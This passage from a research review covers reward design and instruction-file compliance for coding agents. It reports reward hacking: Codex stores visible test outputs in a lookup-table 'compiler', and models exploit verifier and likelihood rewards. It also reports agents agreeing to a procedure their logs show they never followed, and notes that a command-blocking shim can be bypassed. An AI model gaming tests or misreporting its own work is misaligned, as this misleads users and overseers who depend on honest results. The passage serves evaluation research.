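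The verifier reward lowered quality in every version. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where a response newly passed the check. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraint before training, so the difficulty of following the rules doesn't fully explain the loss.

Yoon and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraint *c* and response *y*,

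$$
\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)
$$

The last term doesn't depend on the response. The verifier reward is a proxy for the first term on the right, whether the response meets the constraint, and leaves out the second, whether it is a likely answer to the request. For a request to explain relativistic speed, the average log-probability per token given the request alone was −1.25 for the original answer and −5.05 for the two-sentence answer after verifier-only training.

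Their calibrated reward, CALIF, restores the missing term within limits. Before RL, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. It then computes the average log-probability of both answers given only the request, which gives a lower limit *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> and usually a higher one, *ℓ*<sub>1</sub>. During training, a response with log-probability *ℓ* earns

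$$
r_{\text{CALIF}} =
\begin{cases}
r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\
r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The upper limit is necessary because a model can exploit likelihood too. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded it directly, Qwen3-1.7B's responses became repetitive, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their average quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Penalising the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour preserved quality, but compliance then rose by less than one percentage point.

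On average, CALIF kept quality at its original level and retained about 43% of the compliance gain from training with the verifier reward alone. Some of the other 57% came from answers like "config", which passed the check without meeting the request. CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other instruction-following benchmarks, while verifier-only training did so in 14.

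Likelihood would be a less reliable guide for code, because the request alone would rarely lead the model to write a program that obeys a rule against its habits, such as a ban on `open()`. Tests measure more directly whether the code does what the user asked, provided they cover enough of the request.

### Visible tests and held-out tests

OpenAI found that weak tests, which an incomplete solution can pass, were among the main faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Held-out tests, which the model never sees while it works, can show how much the score on visible tests overstates the solution's correctness.

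*SpecBench*, from May 2026, applies this to large programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification, starter code and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the features. For a database, for example, visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test uses all three in one query. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

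$$
\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}
$$

Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores, and even the strongest models had some gap. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software selected the version of the program to develop further.

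Gaps also grew with the length of the task, measured by the size of a reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gaps, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The line rose 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so length alone poorly predicts the gap in any one run.

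### Does the gap show gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but some of their examples fit the term much better than others. In the clearest case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

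An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software selected by visible score, so it chose the lookup table instead. No training took place, so selection alone can favour gaming, as a reward can.

A database from another run passed every visible test but 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and these parts failed to share information when a query combined features. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking. By their classification, such failures and missed edge cases were far more common than deliberate exploits.

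Imperfect code that doesn't game the tests would also produce a gap, because tests that combine features are harder to pass. If each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others, tests that need four features pass only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, a gap of 24 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. Its developers had not used SpecBench's tests, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Gaming the visible tests can't explain the 14.5-point gap. Most of it came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. The held-out tests for this task include 61 checks for this error reporting, which the visible tests leave out, so they don't just combine the features that the visible tests cover.

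Another experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but the earlier visible tests had not required it. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks, probably because the combinations were hard to get right. A large gap is therefore a good reason to read the code, because a table of stored answers is easy to distinguish from a compiler with bugs.

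## Written rules for coding agents and how they are enforced

The `count_words` prompt covers one function. A maintainer who wants the whole project to avoid `open()` would have to repeat the ban in every prompt, and so would everyone else on the team. Coding agents therefore read an instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. For the word-count project, it might contain:

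```text
- Read files with pathlib. Do not call open().
- Run the full test suite before you report that a task is done.
- Begin every commit message with feat:, fix: or docs:.
```

Each line is a standing rule that applies to every task in the project until someone changes the file. An agent may edit dozens of functions in a session, and a single `open()` in any of them breaks the first rule. Some sessions never touch code that reads files, so a checker first has to determine whether the rule applied. The second rule concerns process, and the finished code looks the same whether or not the agent ran the tests.

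### What instruction files contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 26.3% of 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, 59.6% had one. When a repository had both files, one usually just pointed to the other.

Claude models then split the text into 341,852 statements and classified them. The median project had 818 words of instructions. On average, 53% of a project's statements were rules, and the rest described the project or pointed to commands and documents. Rules about the code appeared in 89% of projects and rules about workflow in 85%. About half the projects had a rule that agents verify their work before declaring it done. Among files with rules about commit messages, 37% required the Conventional Commits format, which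 the third rule above imitates.

Projects sometimes have opposite rules. Of those with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited crediting an AI tool in the message, while about half as many required it. An agent therefore can't rely on what most projects do.

Most directives (74%) came without a reason, which makes borderline cases harder to decide. An agent that knows why the maintainer banned `open()` is more likely to work out whether `fileinput` is acceptable.

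The figures on topics are rough. Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models on a statement's topic only 43% to 50% of the time, though agreement on whether it was a rule or a description was above 80%.

### Rules in real commits

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether agents' real work followed such rules. They collected 6,541 commits (recorded sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 repositories, and matched each commit to the version of the instruction file in force at the time. They then turned the instructions into scripts:

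1. A small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. It classed 6,552 of them as explicit, concrete and visible in the changed files. "Run the linter" is explicit and concrete, but leaves nothing in the files to check.
2. For each of the 6,552, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one compliant and one non-compliant commit in each pair.
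3. The researchers ran every script on every pair. They accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This gave 4,123 instructions a usable script.
4. They ran each script only on commits that touched the kinds of file it was meant for. That left 2,053 instructions with at least one real commit to check.

Average compliance per instruction was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

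This split is partly due to small samples. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and a quarter of instructions had just one, so the rate for those could only be 0% or 100%. Even among instructions with at least five commits, 86% were at one extreme or the other.

Faulty scripts could produce the same pattern. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71%) implemented their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was treating an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script with this mistake will fail nearly every commit. Many others passed anything in which they found no violation. The scripts also examined whole files instead of just the changed lines, so an old `open()` elsewhere in a file would count against every agent that edited it. Some of the rules that agents appeared never to follow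 may therefore have had scripts that no commit could pass.

Even a perfect script couldn't show whether the agent had read the rule. If a project already uses `pathlib` everywhere, an agent that copies the surrounding code will comply even if it never read the rule. Separating the rule's effect from such copying would require commits from the same agents on the same tasks with the rule removed, which Voria and colleagues did not have.

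### Controlled experiments

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that no agent would follow by accident. He used a configuration file to instruct Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions.

Across 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, McMillan varied the length of the file containing the rule, the rule's position, the number of files and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect on compliance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 67.7% with 250 lines and 64.0% with 500. There is good evidence that length and contradiction have no effect, but for position and the number of files, the experiment rules out only effects larger than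 about six percentage points.

The task mattered much more. Sonnet 4.6 marked 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics page but 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also tended to fall during a session, by an average of 5.6% for each further function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% would be at about 57% ten functions later. McMillan noticed this trend only during the analysis, and it varied a lot by task. It was steep for the analytics page and absent, on average, when the agent added a login system.

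Wording can still matter, since some models in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* complied less with prohibitions and conditional policies.

Real files contain many rules at once. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 tasks with an average of 33 checks each. The checks covered the user's request, system prompts, tool descriptions and project files, and LLM judges read the full record of each session. The models passed between 79.8% and 85.6% of individual checks, but passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, complied fully in 40.2% of tasks in the agent program Droid and 20.0% in Kilo, another agent program. When the researchers told four of the models which checks they had failed and let them try again, full compliance rose by 7 to 17 percentage points.

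In Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish following a rule from doing what it requires by default. They ran tasks with a rule withheld and labelled it as opposing the models' defaults if most of nine models didn't do what it required. For rules without such evidence, they used existing labels, some of unknown origin. Twelve models were each given 60 tasks containing 25 to 35 rules. They followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all applicable rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed their defaults.

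On average, models scored 5.8 points lower on the rules that oppose defaults than they did overall. This understates the effect of habit, because those rules make up just over half of the overall score. Models scored roughly 12 points lower on them than on the remaining rules. Whether a rule demanded something or forbade it mattered less. Models broke 23.8% of rules that required an action or a minimum, and 20.8% of those that banned an action or set a maximum.

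| Study | What counts as one result | Who or what checks it | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | One instruction's success rate over real commits | Model-written scripts | 59.8 |
| McMillan | One function | AST search | 60–68 with Sonnet 4.6, depending on file length |
| Ding and colleagues | One check in one task | Three LLM judges | 80–86 |
| Huang and colleagues | One rule in one run | Mostly an LLM judge | 72–86 overall; 66–79 against defaults |

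None of these studies found compliance high enough for a team to stop checking. In all of them, compliance depended heavily on the rule or task. In Harness-IF, for example, the twelve models mostly had trouble with the same rules.

The rates aren't comparable. Many of OctoBench's checks are ones an agent would satisfy anyway, while an agent wouldn't add McMillan's marker without being told to. LLM judges also make different mistakes from scripts. The unit of measurement may matter most. If an agent adds `// @tracked` to 65% of its functions, independently each time, McMillan's method gives a score of 65%, but a script that requires the marker on every function would pass only 0.65⁵ ≈ 12% of commits with five new functions. After three such commits, there is a 69% chance that none has passed, in which case the rule would be counted among the 37.3% that agents "never" follow.

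### When a rule conflicts with the task

The author of a standing rule usually doesn't know what a user will ask for months later, so the rule and the request can conflict. Ding and colleagues built 32 extra tasks, each with one deliberate contradiction. When the user's request contradicted the project file, the models followed the user in 67% to 96% of cases. When a system prompt contradicted the project file, they followed the system prompt in 61% to 94% of cases.

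Huang and colleagues found a different order of precedence in a test with nine older models and four contradictions. Project files tied with system prompts and user requests, and all three prevailed over tool and skill descriptions. Both experiments are small, so it is unclear how much weight an agent will give a project file when other instructions contradict it.

Following the file can also be the wrong choice. In October 2026, Dhuri (*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*) gave four agents the same 278-word file and a series of small programming tasks with hidden tests. One rule was to add idempotency keys, labels that stop a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice. Another was to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify such keys.

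Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode followed the task, and their scores on the hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Each agent followed one rule and broke the other, so a compliance score would depend on which rule was checked. Dhuri wrote both the rules and the tests, and the tests matched the task. The conflict was accidental, as most such conflicts in instruction files probably are.

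### Rules that leave no trace in the code

Suppose a rule requires an agent to read 50 files one at a time. If the agent loads them all with one command and writes a good summary, the summary may not show that the agent broke the rule. An auditor can find the violation in the action log, which records every tool call. The software that runs the tools has to write this log, because the agent's own account also needs checking.

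*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares what agents agree to do with logs of what they did. The gap is the percentage of sessions in which a model agrees to a procedure minus the percentage in which it follows that procedure. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read files individually in all ten sessions but did so in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

In Shin's headline result, six models from 2024 and 2025 complied in none of 60 such sessions. Those sessions used the mildest of four framings, "check these files". With the framing "do NOT batch read", four of the six complied 90% to 100% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. The headline result therefore measures what models do when the procedure gets little emphasis, and doesn't show that they ignore an explicit ban.

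Compliance also depended on the procedure. When told to, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. Shin attributes this difference to training that rewards the text of an answer, which shows the reasons but not the order of steps. The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiments didn't vary the training reward, so they can't confirm it. Average compliance rose from 0% to 75% when Shin removed the tools that let a model read files in bulk or delegate the work.

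People who read only the final text were bad at telling which sessions had complied. The majority of nine raters recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions they saw. Shin argues from information theory that no reader, human or machine, could reliably do better, but the theorem shows only that a reader can't extract more information than the text contains, and the text may contain some. Language models classified 40% to 53% of the same sessions correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. That is far too unreliable for an audit, and reading the log shows directly whether a session complied.

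### Enforcement outside the model

A team can also enforce a rule with software that runs whether or not the agent remembers it. There are four common mechanisms:

| Mechanism | When it acts | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter | When a person, agent or script runs it | Reports a call to `open()` | Covers only rules that someone has coded |
| Hook, a script tied to an event | Before or after a command, edit or commit | Runs the tests before each commit | Someone with control of the machine can usually switch it off |
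| Continuous integration (CI), a server that tests proposed changes | Before a change joins the main code | Refuses a change whose tests fail | Has the submitted change but no record of the steps behind it |
| Permissions | Before the agent acts | Blocks edits to the test folder | Can't judge whether a permitted action was a good one |

These mechanisms can make some process rules unnecessary. If a hook or CI runs the full test suite, the agent does not need a rule telling it to do so before it reports that a task is done. Voria and colleagues suggest the same for commit formats and branching rules, which agents seemed to follow less often than rules about code, though that difference is based on few examples.

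A rule that the agent must read files separately is harder to turn into a CI check, because the result doesn't show how the files were read. Tool permissions work better for this rule, since an agent with no tool for reading files in bulk has fewer ways to break it.

### ContextCov: compiling the file into checks

Somebody still has to write the hooks and linter rules. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automates this for a whole instruction file:

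1. A parser turns the file into a tree of headings and rules. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" keeps both headings, so that it won't apply to the rest of the project.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense alone, such as "For backend testing, use pytest".
3. A model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, source code, code structure that a program can check, and design principles that need judgment.
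4. Claude Code writes a Python check for each rule in the first three groups. For the fourth it writes instructions for an LLM judge. The system tests that each check runs, then stores them all in a file that developers can read and correct.
5. While the agent works, the checks block forbidden commands and report violations in the code. The judge only issues warnings. The agent can then correct its work.

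Checks on commands have to intervene before the commands run, so ContextCov creates small programs with the same names as real ones, such as `npm`, and puts them where the shell searches first. For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids `npm run compile`. The substitute `npm` detects that command, prints the rule and stops, but passes permitted commands on to the real `npm`. An agent could bypass the check by calling the real program by its full path, but Sharma intends the system to catch honest mistakes, not sabotage.

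Ambiguous rules get the strictest reading. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if whoever wrote the rule meant it for only one folder. This causes false rejects, which Sharma considers better than unnoticed violations.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5.2 in OpenCode. The 12 repositories had no suitable instruction files, so a model wrote them from existing documentation and settings. One group of agents received only these files, a second also received comments from another model, and a third received the files and ContextCov's checks. The second and third groups had up to five rounds of correction.

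| Method | Final changes with no violations (of 300) | Share (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 201 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| File and comments from a second model | 151 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| File and ContextCov | 265 | 88.3 | 57.3 |

The detailed counts confirm the reported 88.3% and 67.0%. Both are shares of finished changes with no violations, so they aren't comparable with the rates for single rules above. ContextCov's own checks also decided what counted as a violation, and only the ContextCov group saw the checks' messages and corrected its work in response. The result therefore shows that agents can satisfy these checks when told what is wrong, but it doesn't measure how well their changes met a maintainer's wishes. In a sample of 384 violations that the checks reported in existing code, human reviewers judged 83% to be real, so some of the corrections may have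 been unnecessary.

The 50.3% figure is less certain because the paper reports the same numbers, 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations, for a separate evaluation in which the second model judged those changes by its own standards. One set may have been copied by mistake, so the figure is weak evidence that comments from a model make compliance worse.

The column for tasks solved is more independent because SWE-bench's own hidden tests determined the results. ContextCov's gain of 4.3 points over the file alone was statistically significant. The group with comments from a second model had as many rounds of correction available but solved no more tasks than the group without feedback, so extra rounds can't easily explain the gain. The average task took 422 seconds with ContextCov and 328 with the file alone.

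### Do instruction files help at all?

Studies of whether instruction files help agents complete tasks have mixed results. According to Voria and colleagues, an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by language models slightly lowered the share of tasks agents solved, while files written by developers slightly raised it, and that costs rose by about 20%. By contrast, Lulla and colleagues found that agents with an AGENTS.md finished in 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens.

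Both results are plausible because a file that names the right build command saves the agent a search, while one that requires running the full test suite after every edit adds work. In the second case, the cost is higher partly because the agent follows the instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents used tools named in the file far more often than tools it didn't mention, so the files changed how agents worked.

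Task success is a poor measure of many of these rules, since hidden tests rarely depend on whether the code uses `pathlib` or how a commit message is formatted. When rules do raise task success, their content may not be the reason. Zarzycki cites an experiment in which random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones.
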